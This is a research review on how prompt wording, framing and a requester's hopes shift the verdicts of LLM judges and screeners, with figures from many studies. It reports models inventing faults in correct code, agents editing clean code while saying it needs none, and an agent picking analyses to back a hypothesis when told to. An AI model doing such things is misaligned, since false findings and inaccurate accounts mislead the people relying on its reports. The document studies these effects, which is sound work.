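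In Weng and colleagues' figures, changing the threshold had more than four times the effect of equivalent rewording, even for Gemini, the judge most sensitive to such rewording. These figures contradict their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". The most disruptive equivalent rewrite moved the policy's exceptions to the front, which changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond chance.

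Softening "must not" to "should avoid" changed surprisingly few verdicts, at most 6.1% beyond chance. Most of the shift between the strict and lenient policies therefore probably comes from phrases that set how much is enough to count, such as "any violation". Fox's "at all" in the NEH prompt is one such phrase.

### Shifts that nobody requested

In their main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri varied only what the model had done earlier in the conversation and never asked for leniency. The model had either audited and repaired a different solution or, in a control version of matched length, restated a maths problem in its own words.

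Compared with that control, the completed audit-and-repair exchange reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 points across the 15 combinations of model and wording. With the main wording, it reduced them by 8.8 points for Ministral, 4.0 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3.6 for Qwen3.6-35B. In Qwen3.6-35B, the exchange had about twice the estimated effect of an explicit push for leniency.

With no earlier conversation, Ministral reported errors in 69.1% of correct solutions and 96.9% of faulty ones. After the exchange, the figures were 62.6% and 95.7%. By the formulas in the first section, the threshold, c, rose from −1.18 to −1.02, while discrimination, d′, barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40. The shift in c was statistically clear in 13 of the 15 combinations after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ was clear, although 13 of the 15 estimates were positive. A change in d′ had to be about twice as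 large as a change in c to be detectable, so a small gain in discrimination remains possible.

Ministral's later false alarms fell by a further 4 to 6 points when the earlier exchange involved finding and fixing a real error, the opposite of what we would expect if the model simply repeated its earlier verdict. The results for the other two models were unclear, and no single part of the exchange explained the effect in all three.

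The shift was mostly an improvement, because these models had been flagging too much. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms from the version without an earlier exchange and judged 41 plainly wrong, eight defensible on a stricter reading, and one a likely mistake in the answer key. In one, Ministral flagged a calculation about lemon trees while conceding the result was correct. When the researchers switched on step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models, false-alarm rates fell to about 6%. The exchange still removed nearly a fifth of the remaining false alarms but no longer improved overall performance. In Gemma-4-31B, one of the two models that had ignored the added sentences, the exchange instead raised the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points.

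Mazaheri and Mazaheri also added sentences about who would repair the solution next. Whether the prompt assigned the repair to the same model or to another made no detectable difference, with estimated effects below 0.4 points. Making the repair conditional had a larger effect, at least in Qwen3.6-27B, which raised about 3 points more false alarms when it would have to repair the solution only if it reported an error than when it would have to repair it regardless. If the model were avoiding work, it would have reported fewer errors. In the two Qwen models, every clear change in d′ caused by these sentences was a decrease, so mentioning a later repair could make a model less accurate at checking.

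Other surrounding text can make a checker stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke one. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked each criterion. The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations however detailed the account, but the accounts led some models to reject many more of the good ones. In the most affected model, wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%.

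The accounts always argued for the recommendation and the reviewers moved against it, so a wish to agree can't explain the result. Part of the problem was that some review excerpts didn't name the restaurant they described. Adding the names sharply reduced wrongful rejections but did not eliminate them. The effect occurred mainly in three open models, while two versions of Claude Opus barely changed. Chen and colleagues interpret the effect as a shift in threshold. That is plausible, but when the hit rate is already near 100%, a rising false-alarm rate can also lower d′, so the formulas can't cleanly separate a shift in threshold from a loss of sensitivity.

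A large shift in the kind of error can involve very few items. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct. With a long prompt containing principles and examples, the share was 52.4%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. But the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, so each made only about 21 errors. At that accuracy, the number of wrong answers accepted would fall from about 17 to 11, a difference of 1% of the 600 answers. Some of the shift may also come from following instructions, because the long prompt explained in more detail what to accept.

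### "When in doubt, include"

Medical reviewers often ask for a loose threshold. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested several models on 7,741 abstracts from a review of symptoms that precede psychosis. Human reviewers had selected 659 of the abstracts for full-text reading and eventually included 71 studies.

In the original prompt, the researchers told the model to include an abstract only if it met every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. Most models missed the great majority of the 659. The researchers then revised the criteria for three of the cheaper models, telling them to "lean towards inclusion" when a study met the main requirements and to include unsure cases that reported relevant prevalence data. The values of c and d′ below follow from the published counts.

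| Model and criteria | Relevant abstracts flagged (of 659) | False alarms (of 7,082) | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, original | 99 (15%) | 91 (1.3%) | 1.63 | 1.20 |
| Grok 4 Fast, revised | 408 (62%) | 1,548 (21.9%) | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| Gemini Flash, original | 45 (7%) | 19 (0.3%) | 2.14 | 1.30 |
| Gemini Flash, revised | 194 (29%) | 374 (5.3%) | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5-nano, original | 97 (15%) | 267 (3.8%) | 1.41 | 0.73 |
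| GPT-5-nano, revised | 127 (19%) | 358 (5.1%) | 1.25 | 0.77 |

Grok's list grew from 190 abstracts to 1,956, and its precision fell from 52% to 21%. But the longer list contained 60 of the 71 studies in the finished review, up from 31. Godhwani and Benrimoh use an estimate of 30 seconds per abstract for an experienced reviewer, so reading the 1,766 extra abstracts would take about 15 hours. Most review teams would gladly do that to recover 29 studies.

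The increase can't be attributed to the wording about doubt alone, because the researchers also reorganised the criteria under headings, defined the early symptoms and dropped an exclusion for studies that had recruited only people with such symptoms. These edits changed the inclusion rule as well as the threshold. The surrounding prompt still included an instruction to exclude any abstract that failed a single criterion. GPT-5-nano may have given more weight to that instruction, which would explain why its list grew by only a third.

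The small falls in d′ for Grok and Gemini may not be real losses of discrimination, because the formulas assume equally wide curves and that may not hold here. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested this assumption with three small models answering trivia questions. In every condition the widths were unequal, and the "signal" curve, for correct answers, was wider than the curve for wrong answers.

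If the members' curve is wider than the non-members', loosening the threshold lowers the calculated d′ even when neither curve moves. z(hit rate) then rises by less than z(false-alarm rate), and the ratio of the two rises equals the width of the non-members' curve divided by that of the members'. Between the two prompts, Gemini's z(hit rate) rose by 0.95 and its z(false-alarm rate) by 1.17, a ratio of 0.81. Grok's ratio was 0.92. Cacioli's ratios ran from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so moderately unequal curves could account for the fall in d′ in both models. However, Cacioli's ratios came from trivia, which is a different task, and two prompts per model are too few to measure the widths.

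Cacioli also varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. He expected it to act like a change of threshold, but it also altered the measured discrimination. Comparing two screening prompts therefore requires using the same temperature for both.

Some screening software includes the preference for inclusion by default. The prompt generated by the browser tool in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) asks the model for each abstract's probability of inclusion and also tells it "when in doubt, include". If the probability is supposed to reflect the evidence, the preference for inclusion belongs in the cut-off applied afterwards. Including it in the prompt may inflate the probabilities, and a user who then chooses a low cut-off would loosen the screen twice.

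### Stating the base rate and judging in batches

In the base-rate experiment by Hida and colleagues, adding a sentence about how rare relevant papers are hardly moved the models' thresholds, though this information should also affect them. When the models judged one abstract at a time, at most 2.3% of verdicts changed for Llama 3.3 70B and 6.3% for GPT-5-mini, with no consistent direction. When Llama judged 20 abstracts at once, the added sentence changed none of its 6,642 verdicts.

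Batching had a larger effect, although it gave the models no new information about the rule or the base rate. GPT-5-mini was steadier than Llama, changing 1.3% to 14% of its verdicts depending on the review. Its share of flagged abstracts moved by less than one percentage point in three reviews, rose by 6 points in a fourth and fell by 11 points in the one review where about half the papers were relevant.

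An unrequested shift can both help and harm, as it did in one of Llama's reviews, which had 71 relevant papers among 2,048. Batching led Llama to flag 101 papers it had previously rejected, of which 29 were relevant, and to reject 13 it had previously flagged, all of them relevant. The net gain was 16 relevant papers, with 72 more false alarms. Hida and colleagues' main performance score, which gives extra weight to finding relevant papers, rose from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 verdicts got worse and only 29 got better. They ran each condition once, with a single arrangement of the batches, so another arrangement might give different numbers.

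### Changing what counts as a member

A definition can change the count without mentioning strictness. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans and four language models to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For each kind, the researchers wrote three definitions based on different concepts from the literature, each in a short and a long version. "Linguistic bias", for example, could mean slanted word choice, grammar that hides who did something, or demeaning labels. Every participant saw only one definition of each kind of bias, so nobody could compare definitions.

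The table gives the largest difference in average rating between any two of the three concepts.

| Who rated | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

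Changing the concept in the definition affected the models' ratings more than people's in every case except Llama on gender bias, where Llama rated nearly every article close to 1 under all three definitions. Lengthening the definition with explanation and examples, while keeping the same concept, clearly affected people's ratings only for linguistic bias, and its effects on the models' ratings were small and inconsistent.

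These ratings can be roughly converted into yes-or-no verdicts. People gave an average rating of 3.77 when linguistic bias was defined as word choice and 2.97 when it was defined as demeaning labels. If a screen flagged every article rated 4 or higher, and the ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is about what the published effect sizes imply, it would flag about 57% of articles under the first definition and about 36% under the second.

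Wessel and colleagues suggest that people apply their own general idea of bias whatever definition they are given, while models follow the wording more literally. This helps a requester who has chosen a rule carefully. But when a category is vague, such as "DEI" or "can cut", the model has to supply a concept, and the requester may never learn which one it used. The models' stated confidence was nearly constant, so it gave little warning. For three of the four kinds of bias, the definition mattered most for articles in the middle of the scale, so changing a definition, like moving a threshold, mainly affects borderline items.

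### Obedience or an unrequested shift?

A shift in the expected direction counts as obedience only if the prompt asks for it and it is larger than the shift neutral text would produce. The switch from a strict to a lenient policy easily meets both conditions. Qwen3.6-35B's response to the strictness sentence meets them only in part, because a plain restatement produced more than half of the same increase. The longer lists from OLIVER are also mostly obedience, but to several changes made together, including a different rule. Obedience to the rule explains the ratings under new definitions without any shift in threshold.

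A finished repair, an account of someone else's checks, a batch of 20 abstracts and an exception moved to the front of a policy all had effects that nobody requested. Most of these effects were smaller than the instructed ones. The audit-and-repair exchange removed 9% to 25% of false alarms, which in the budget screen would mean 9 to 24 fewer lines on a list of 140, whereas Grok's list grew tenfold under OLIVER's revised criteria. The unrequested effects also went in both directions, so they don't show a general tendency to flag more.

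None of these experiments stated a wish for a longer or shorter list while changing nothing else. The effect of an explicit instruction may not be an upper limit on the effect of such a wish, even though a hint is weaker than an order. An old repair job in the conversation seems to have made Qwen3.6-35B more lenient than an explicit instruction did.

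## Does asking for problems produce false finds?

An instruction to be strict or lenient is about how much evidence is enough. "Find the faults in these invoices" doesn't mention a standard of evidence, but it implies that some of the invoices contain faults. Linguists call this assumption a presupposition, and it remains when the sentence is negated. "I didn't find the faults" still implies that there are some, while "Is there a fault in this invoice?" doesn't. A model that treats this presupposition as true has a reason to keep looking until it finds something, even if nobody asked it to lower its standards.

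A presupposition can be useful information, much like a base rate. How far it should change a verdict depends on how many items the model sees at once. Suppose that 5% of invoices are faulty and that faults occur independently. A list of 1,000 is practically certain to contain a faulty invoice, so "find the faults" adds almost no information. A batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing one, and learning that it does raises each invoice's probability of being faulty from 5% to about 8%. But if the prompt says "find the fault" and contains a single invoice, a model that believes the request should flag that invoice every time. In many screens, the model receives items one at a time with the same wording, so a presupposition that is true of the whole list is false in 95% of the prompts.

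### Looking for violations

Shahriar's team compared a request to look for problems with a request to confirm that all was well, using items with known answers. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. One prompt asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" and another to "identify potential violations" of them. A neutral prompt asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. The code and the required form of the answer stayed the same. These are the hit rates and false-alarm rates for six of the models, in percent:

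| Model | Neutral | Verify compliance | Identify violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 39 / 38 | 45 / 44 | 76 / 75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33 / 28 | 43 / 45 | 65 / 64 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52 / 49 | 38 / 38 | 68 / 64 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82 / 83 | 66 / 81 | 92 / 96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 / 86 | 83 / 79 | 94 / 93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91 / 91 | 82 / 89 | 97 / 99 |

All eight models flagged more code when asked to find violations than when asked to verify compliance. False-alarm rates rose by 8 to 30 points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising by 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 23. Hit rates rose by similar amounts, so the models found more real vulnerabilities but were no better at telling them from safe code. For Qwen3 Coder, the threshold for flagging code (c) fell from 0.29 under the neutral prompt to −0.68 under the request for violations, while its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code (d′) stayed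 at about 0.02 or 0.03.

A d′ that low means the model was practically guessing. The others did little better, which probably made them easier to sway. A model that can tell faulty items from sound ones should have fewer doubtful cases where the wording could change its judgment. The effect could be much smaller in a screen with clear evidence and a precise rule.

The two requests also differ in more than what they presuppose. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that checking for compliance and looking for violations are different tasks. Code can break a guideline without being vulnerable, which may be why DeepSeek's false-alarm rate rose from 28% to 45% even when it was asked to verify compliance. Only the request for violations includes the word "potential", which gives the model a reason to report weaker cases. The experiment therefore combines a search for problems with a looser threshold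 for reporting them.

Another pair of prompts kept the neutral question and added a sentence about consequences. One sentence warned that missing vulnerable code could lead to a security breach. It hardly changed the models' average hit rate (−0.2 points), whereas asking for violations raised it by 16 points. Some models already flagged nearly everything, but the difference also appeared in Qwen3 Coder, which had room to flag more. It found 42% of the vulnerabilities after the warning and 76% when asked for violations. The other sentence said that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays, and it lowered the average hit rate by 25 points. At least in these models, asking for problems increased the number of flags far more than explaining why a missed problem would matter.

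### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Requests to review code often ask for a repair as well. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether asking for a repair changes the verdict. They took more than 700 programming tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs collections and paired each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it.

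The shortest prompt asked only for "Yes" or "No", and a second also asked for a brief explanation. A third asked the model to explain and fix the code if its answer was "No". The table gives the percentage of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected. These rejections are false alarms, although Jin and Chen call them false negatives because they treat correct code as the positive class. The last column comes from a separate run of the third prompt, which served as the baseline for a later experiment.

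| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | With fix, separate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 25.0 |

The increase is large and repeatable for GPT-4o and Llama. Mistral rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict, and more only when it also had to offer a fix. Gemini's increase did not recur in the separate run. On MBPP, Gemini rejected 34.7% of correct programs when asked for just a verdict. With the fix request, it rejected 39.6% in the first run and 30.1% in the second, so the effect may just be variation between runs.

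GPT-4o did catch more faults with the longer prompts. On MBPP, it accepted 19 faulty programs when asked only for a verdict and almost none when asked for an explanation and a fix. But it also rejected 451 correct programs instead of 184. Half of the programs in this test were faulty, which makes the tradeoff look better than it would in most screens. If only 50 programs in 1,000 were faulty, then at the same rates GPT-4o would reject about 885 programs instead of about 390, and the share of rejected programs that were actually faulty would fall from 12% to under 6%.

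Both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation or fix. A model produces its text in order, so if it followed the instructions, writing about the code could not have led it to report a fault. The request for an explanation or a fix must itself have affected the verdict.

Asking for a fix suggests that something is broken, but the form also called for an explanation and a repair only after a "No". A model might answer "No" because the request suggested a problem, or because that answer let it complete the form. One of Mazaheri and Mazaheri's models also raised more false alarms when a repair depended on reporting an error, so the form may be part of the cause. A better test would require equal work after either answer, such as a fix after "No" and a worked example after "Yes".

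The effect of requesting an explanation is harder to explain by presupposition. The prompt asked why the code did or didn't meet the requirement, without favouring either answer, yet it more than doubled GPT-4o's false-alarm rate. Perhaps GPT-4o inferred that the user wanted a more critical review. Jin and Chen accept that a longer prompt may suggest stricter criteria, and they tested only one wording of each prompt. The user's apparent wish for faults therefore explains at most part of the increase in false alarms.

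In 48% of 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections, the models claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, they enforced a requirement that the task didn't contain. They rarely complained about style or speed. This looks more like inventing faults than like treating minor flaws as faults, although an explanation written after the verdict may be a justification rather than the original reason.

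A proposed fix can also help expose a false alarm. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the repaired one on the same tests. If both pass and behave identically, the repair was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to "Yes". Averaged over the five models, this cut the false-alarm rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, though accepted faults rose slightly in most cases. However, the filter used the collections' own tests, which the correct programs were supposed to pass anyway, and someone screening contracts or grants has no equivalent tests.

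### Improving code that is already clean

Refactoring code means reorganising it without changing what it does. A request to refactor presupposes that the code can be improved and also instructs the model to improve it. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, examined what happens when there is nothing left to improve. They tested two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which let a model edit files directly, on 50 short, clean implementations of standard algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked for refactoring ten times in a row and was not allowed to say what to change, where or why.

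Five models went through this with all 60 programs, for 3,000 turns in total, and left the code unchanged in only 454. The first edit was often worthwhile, because standard measures of complexity and maintainability improved sharply after one pass and then levelled off. Even if all 454 unchanged turns were among the 2,700 that came after the first pass, the models edited the code in 83% of those later turns, when the main improvement was over.

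On the short algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged at about the third request on average, while the three GPT models generally kept editing until near the tenth. But after that first pause, Opus 4.8 went on to change 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained. When models made no edit, they explicitly declined in 83% of cases and asked for a concrete goal in 61%, so they could sometimes challenge the assumption behind the request.

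Jiang and colleagues also report that models edited code in the same turn as they said it needed no change, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found these statements with a keyword search, and while tuning it they treated a match in a turn with edits as a false match. They then counted the matches in such turns that remained after tuning as contradictions by the model. Some of these may also be false matches.

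This is the closest case of models supplying what a request assumes, but it isn't a yes-or-no judgment. "No" is an ordinary answer in a screen, whereas making no edit here meant refusing an order that the user kept repeating, so obedience could explain much of the result. The researchers also didn't compare the order with a request such as "Refactor this only if it needs it", which would show how much the assumption itself contributed. When they varied how much reasoning GPT-5.5 used on one small program, it made substantial edits at every level.

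The nearest equivalent in screening is a manager who complains that the list is too short. A model that behaved like these agents would lengthen the list after every complaint.

### Naming a label or an answer

A prompt can draw attention to a category without assuming that the item belongs there. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Each answer was correct for a third of the pairs. The researchers also tested prompts with one added sentence that emphasised a particular answer, such as an instruction to focus on whether the first sentence made the second false. The table shows how many more pairs per 100 received the emphasised answer than with a neutral prompt.

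| Model | "Implies" emphasised | "Contradicts" emphasised | "Leaves open" emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | +23.8 | +13.4 | +26.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.2 | +8.0 | +16.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −4.6 | +10.4 | +23.6 |

Seven of the nine changes clearly favoured the emphasised answer. Emphasising "implies" had almost no effect in Qwen and the opposite effect in Mistral.

Many of the additional contradictions were real. Based on the published hit rates, true contradictions made up about 85% of Mistral's net increase, two-thirds of Qwen's and 39% of SmolLM2's. Random picks would have been right a third of the time, so SmolLM2 did only slightly better than chance. Mistral had found 19% of the contradictions under the neutral prompt, and the emphasis raised its overall accuracy from 62% to 71%. Asking a model to look for something can therefore correct a threshold that was too strict.

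Asking for problems can also overcorrect. In a second task, the same models checked claims against evidence. When the prompt emphasised evidence against the claim, Mistral recognised 30% of refuted claims, up from 11%, but only 38% of supported claims, down from 71%, and its overall accuracy fell. The emphasis didn't help SmolLM2, which recognised no refuted claims under any of the prompts.

Naming a specific answer had a larger effect in *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open models on questions from law, finance and medicine. For example, a model might read an account of a legal problem and choose its category. The neutral wording listed the options, while other versions asked whether the answer was one particular option. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the question named the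 right option, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Naming a wrong option lowered accuracy for seven of the nine models and raised it by 1 or 2 points for Mistral 24B and Phi-4.

The researchers distinguish this from social pressure, because the user expresses no feelings and doesn't argue. They attribute it to reasoning from a false presupposition. That is plausible for a question such as "This is a consumer question, right?", but "Is this a consumer question?" proposes an answer without presupposing it. The experiment doesn't show the models' reasoning, since they had to answer immediately in a few words. They may have just favoured whichever option the question mentioned.

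Larger models in the same family were swayed much less by suggestions. When the question named an option without offering a reason, Llama 3.1 8B was right 84% of the time if the option was right and 34% if it was wrong. The 70-billion-parameter version was right 67% and 61% of the time, so the gap shrank from 50 points to 6. Most of the smaller model's apparent skill on questions that named the right option came from following the suggestion. Someone who tested a screen only on items that really belonged in the category could likewise mistake a readiness to say "yes" for accuracy.

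### Opposite questions

Asking the opposite question can reveal this readiness. Suppose a model calls 30% of budget lines wasteful when asked "Is this wasteful?" and 80% worthwhile when asked "Is this worthwhile?" If every line is one or the other, the second answer implies that only 20% are wasteful. The 10-point difference comes from the wording. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 LLM judges this way on four tasks and treated the inconsistencies as a framing bias. Such a difference doesn't by itself show that a model favors the answer the requester seems to want, because a model that habitually says "yes" would produce it too.

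Disagreement about what a vague category means can't explain every such effect. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) used simple comparisons of numbers with objectively correct answers ("more", "less" or "equal") and found that the wording of the question still caused errors in a consistent direction. But the direction can depend on the task. In tests of social bias, *DeFrame* (2026) found that negatively worded questions generally did more harm on one benchmark and positively worded ones on another. The gap between the two wordings was usually smaller in larger models.

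## Do labels and findings bend toward what a researcher hopes for?

Researchers usually have a stake in what they find, because a study that confirms its hypothesis is easier to publish. Psychologists have worried for more than sixty years about demand effects in the people they study. The same worry applies to language models, which researchers now use to label the texts in a study and sometimes to analyse its data. Labelling is a form of screening because each label puts a text in or out of a category, and the finding often depends on how many texts are in that category.

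### How people respond to a researcher's hopes

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey a hypothesis to participants. These cues include campus rumours, the way the researcher recruits people, and the procedure itself. A student who takes the same test before and after a treatment will guess that the researcher expects a change. Orne thought his "good subjects" wanted the study to succeed because they valued science and wanted their effort to be useful.

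Subjects could be extremely cooperative. In one pilot study, the experimenter gave each person about 2,000 sheets of additions, with 224 sums on a sheet, and left the room. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the subjects did. Other people worked for hours even though a card told them to tear up each sheet after finishing it. They assumed the task was a test of endurance. Each group had only three or four people, and these tasks show that people obey instructions, not that they change their answers to fit a hypothesis. As evidence that they do change their answers, Orne cites an earlier experiment in which an effect appeared only in subjects who could say what the experimenter expected.

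Orne also suspected that cues work best when they convey the experiment's purpose "effectively but not obviously". He thought that subjects who fully know what the researcher expects may overcorrect in an effort to be honest. If models behaved the same way, a hint in the prompt could shift their labels more than stating the hypothesis openly would.

Professionals' judgments can also shift toward what the side that hired them would want. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same case files, using two standard instruments for assessing risk. They led some of the experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores,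 by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference that large, if 10% of the defence's experts scored an offender above some cut-off, about a third of the prosecution's would.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution experts' scores on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, averaged about three points higher than defence experts' in all three main cases. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. Some of those gaps are ordinary disagreement. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the prosecution's score would still be more than six points higher in about one pair in six if the hiring side made no difference.

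The experts differed less on the second instrument, the Static-99, which Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgment. That fits the idea that a precise inclusion rule reduces tilt toward the requester. The experiment comes close to isolating this tilt, because the files stayed the same and only the requester's side changed. But the offenders had no correct scores, so we can't tell which side's experts were less accurate. Experts also have a motive that a model lacks, since an attorney who likes their scores may hire them again.

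### How labels turn into false findings

Small labelling errors can produce a false finding. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Conservative speeches frame issues in economic terms more often than Labour speeches do, and the true share is 20% for both parties. A model correctly flags 90% of each party's economic speeches. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other Labour speeches and 10% of the other Conservative ones, perhaps because Conservatives mention taxes more often in passing. In total, it flags 22% of Labour speeches and 26% of Conservative ones. With 1,000 speeches from each party, that difference is statistically significant (p is about 0.04), even though the parties don't differ and the model labelled 92% of the speeches correctly.

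Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling choices lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several paraphrased prompts, producing 13 million labels. They used these to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one the reference labels support.

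The study measures accidental error as the share of reasonable set-ups (combinations of model, prompt and settings) that lead to a wrong conclusion. This share averaged 31% for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. It was about 5% for detecting humour and over 65% for classifying ideology with some set-ups. It approached 70% for hypotheses with p-values close to the usual 0.05 threshold, where a few changed labels can reverse the result. The errors hid real effects more often than they produced false ones, so accidental errors would more often disappoint a researcher who hopes to find an effect.

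Wrong results are much easier to produce deliberately. Baumann and colleagues checked whether at least one of their set-ups gave the wrong answer that a dishonest researcher might want. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one set-up produced a significant result. For 98.1% of the true effects, at least one set-up hid the effect, and for 68.3%, at least one showed a significant difference in the wrong direction.

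The deliberate figures are so much higher because the researcher can choose a set-up after seeing the results. If each set-up had a one-in-five chance of giving a false positive, and the errors were independent, trying 13 of them would give a 94% chance of at least one. A researcher could therefore get the finding they hoped for even if none of the 13 prompts mentioned the hypothesis and the hope didn't influence any label. The VA's prompt could have drifted toward cutting contracts in a similar way, if edits to it corrected only for the contracts it had missed.

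Prompt choices made in good faith can also change an estimate substantially. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), three small open models labelled 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. Mistral-7B labelled 43.9% of the tweets as opposed under a neutral prompt, 37.1% when the prompt added language about safety, fairness and avoiding harm, and 53.9% when the prompt let it reason briefly first. All three models undercounted opposition under all four prompts, and this shared error was larger than most of the differences between prompts.

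Kotte also found an estimate that was right only because the model's errors cancelled out. In a sample of 500 tweets, 43% were hateful, and another model, Zephyr-7B, labelled 43% as hateful. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 others. Mistral flagged 75% of the same sample. The published error rates imply that Mistral separated hateful tweets from the rest slightly better than Zephyr did (d′ of 1.37 against 1.19), but used a far looser threshold for calling a tweet hateful (c of −0.95 against 0.12). Someone who compared only the totals would have picked Zephyr, even though it was slightly worse at telling the tweets apart.

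Changing the role assigned to a language model can have an even larger effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which of two business models was more likely to succeed, from the viewpoint of an investor, the startup's founder or an environmental activist. The activist's answers differed from the founder's by 85 percentage points and from the investor's by 69. The researchers used only one pair of business models, with 20 repeats per role, so the result may depend as much on that pair as on the roles. The prompt also asked the model to adopt each viewpoint, and an activist and a founder might reasonably judge success differently.

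In a more telling comparison, the same study kept the investor's role and added one sentence saying who backed a particular business model. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk moved the answers by 12 to 13 points compared with naming an unknown person. This shift is partly reasonable, because a famous investor's support can attract money and may be evidence that the business will succeed.

None of these labelling studies varied what the researcher hoped to find. Baumann and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, Kotte added advice on safety or reasoning, and Camuffo and colleagues changed whose judgment the model should imitate. Like the results from changing the definition of media bias, their results show that labels can change a lot, but they don't show that a researcher's hopes would change them.

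### An assigned belief and an order

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) did put an expected result into the prompt, though they tested agents that analyse data, not models that label items. They asked two agents that write and run their own code, Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5), whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. 73 teams of human researchers had already studied this question with the same survey data. Each agent carried out the whole analysis, from the research plan to the written conclusion, 20 times under each of three prompts.

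One prompt was neutral. Another told the agent that it was a social scientist who "believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies" and therefore favours tougher immigration laws. A third told it to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The researchers then recorded whether each conclusion supported the hypothesis.

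| Runs concluding in support (of 20) | Neutral | Assigned belief | Order to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The assigned belief hardly affected the agents' estimates. Averaged over all the statistical models an agent ran, the estimated effect of immigration went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations in both agents. The estimates of human teams with anti-immigration views leaned somewhat more toward their beliefs, averaging −0.013 compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. Yet in each of those groups, only two of the 24 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, so the researchers' views didn't change their verdicts either.

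The small rise in the agents' supportive conclusions may well be noise, as Alizadeh and colleagues treat it, but 20 runs per prompt are too few to exclude a moderate effect. For Claude Code, the change from 2 to 5 supportive conclusions out of 20 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 38. The prompt also gave the belief to the character the agent was playing and didn't say that the person asking wanted a particular result. The experiment is therefore only a rough guide to how a model would respond to a manager who expresses a hope for cuts.

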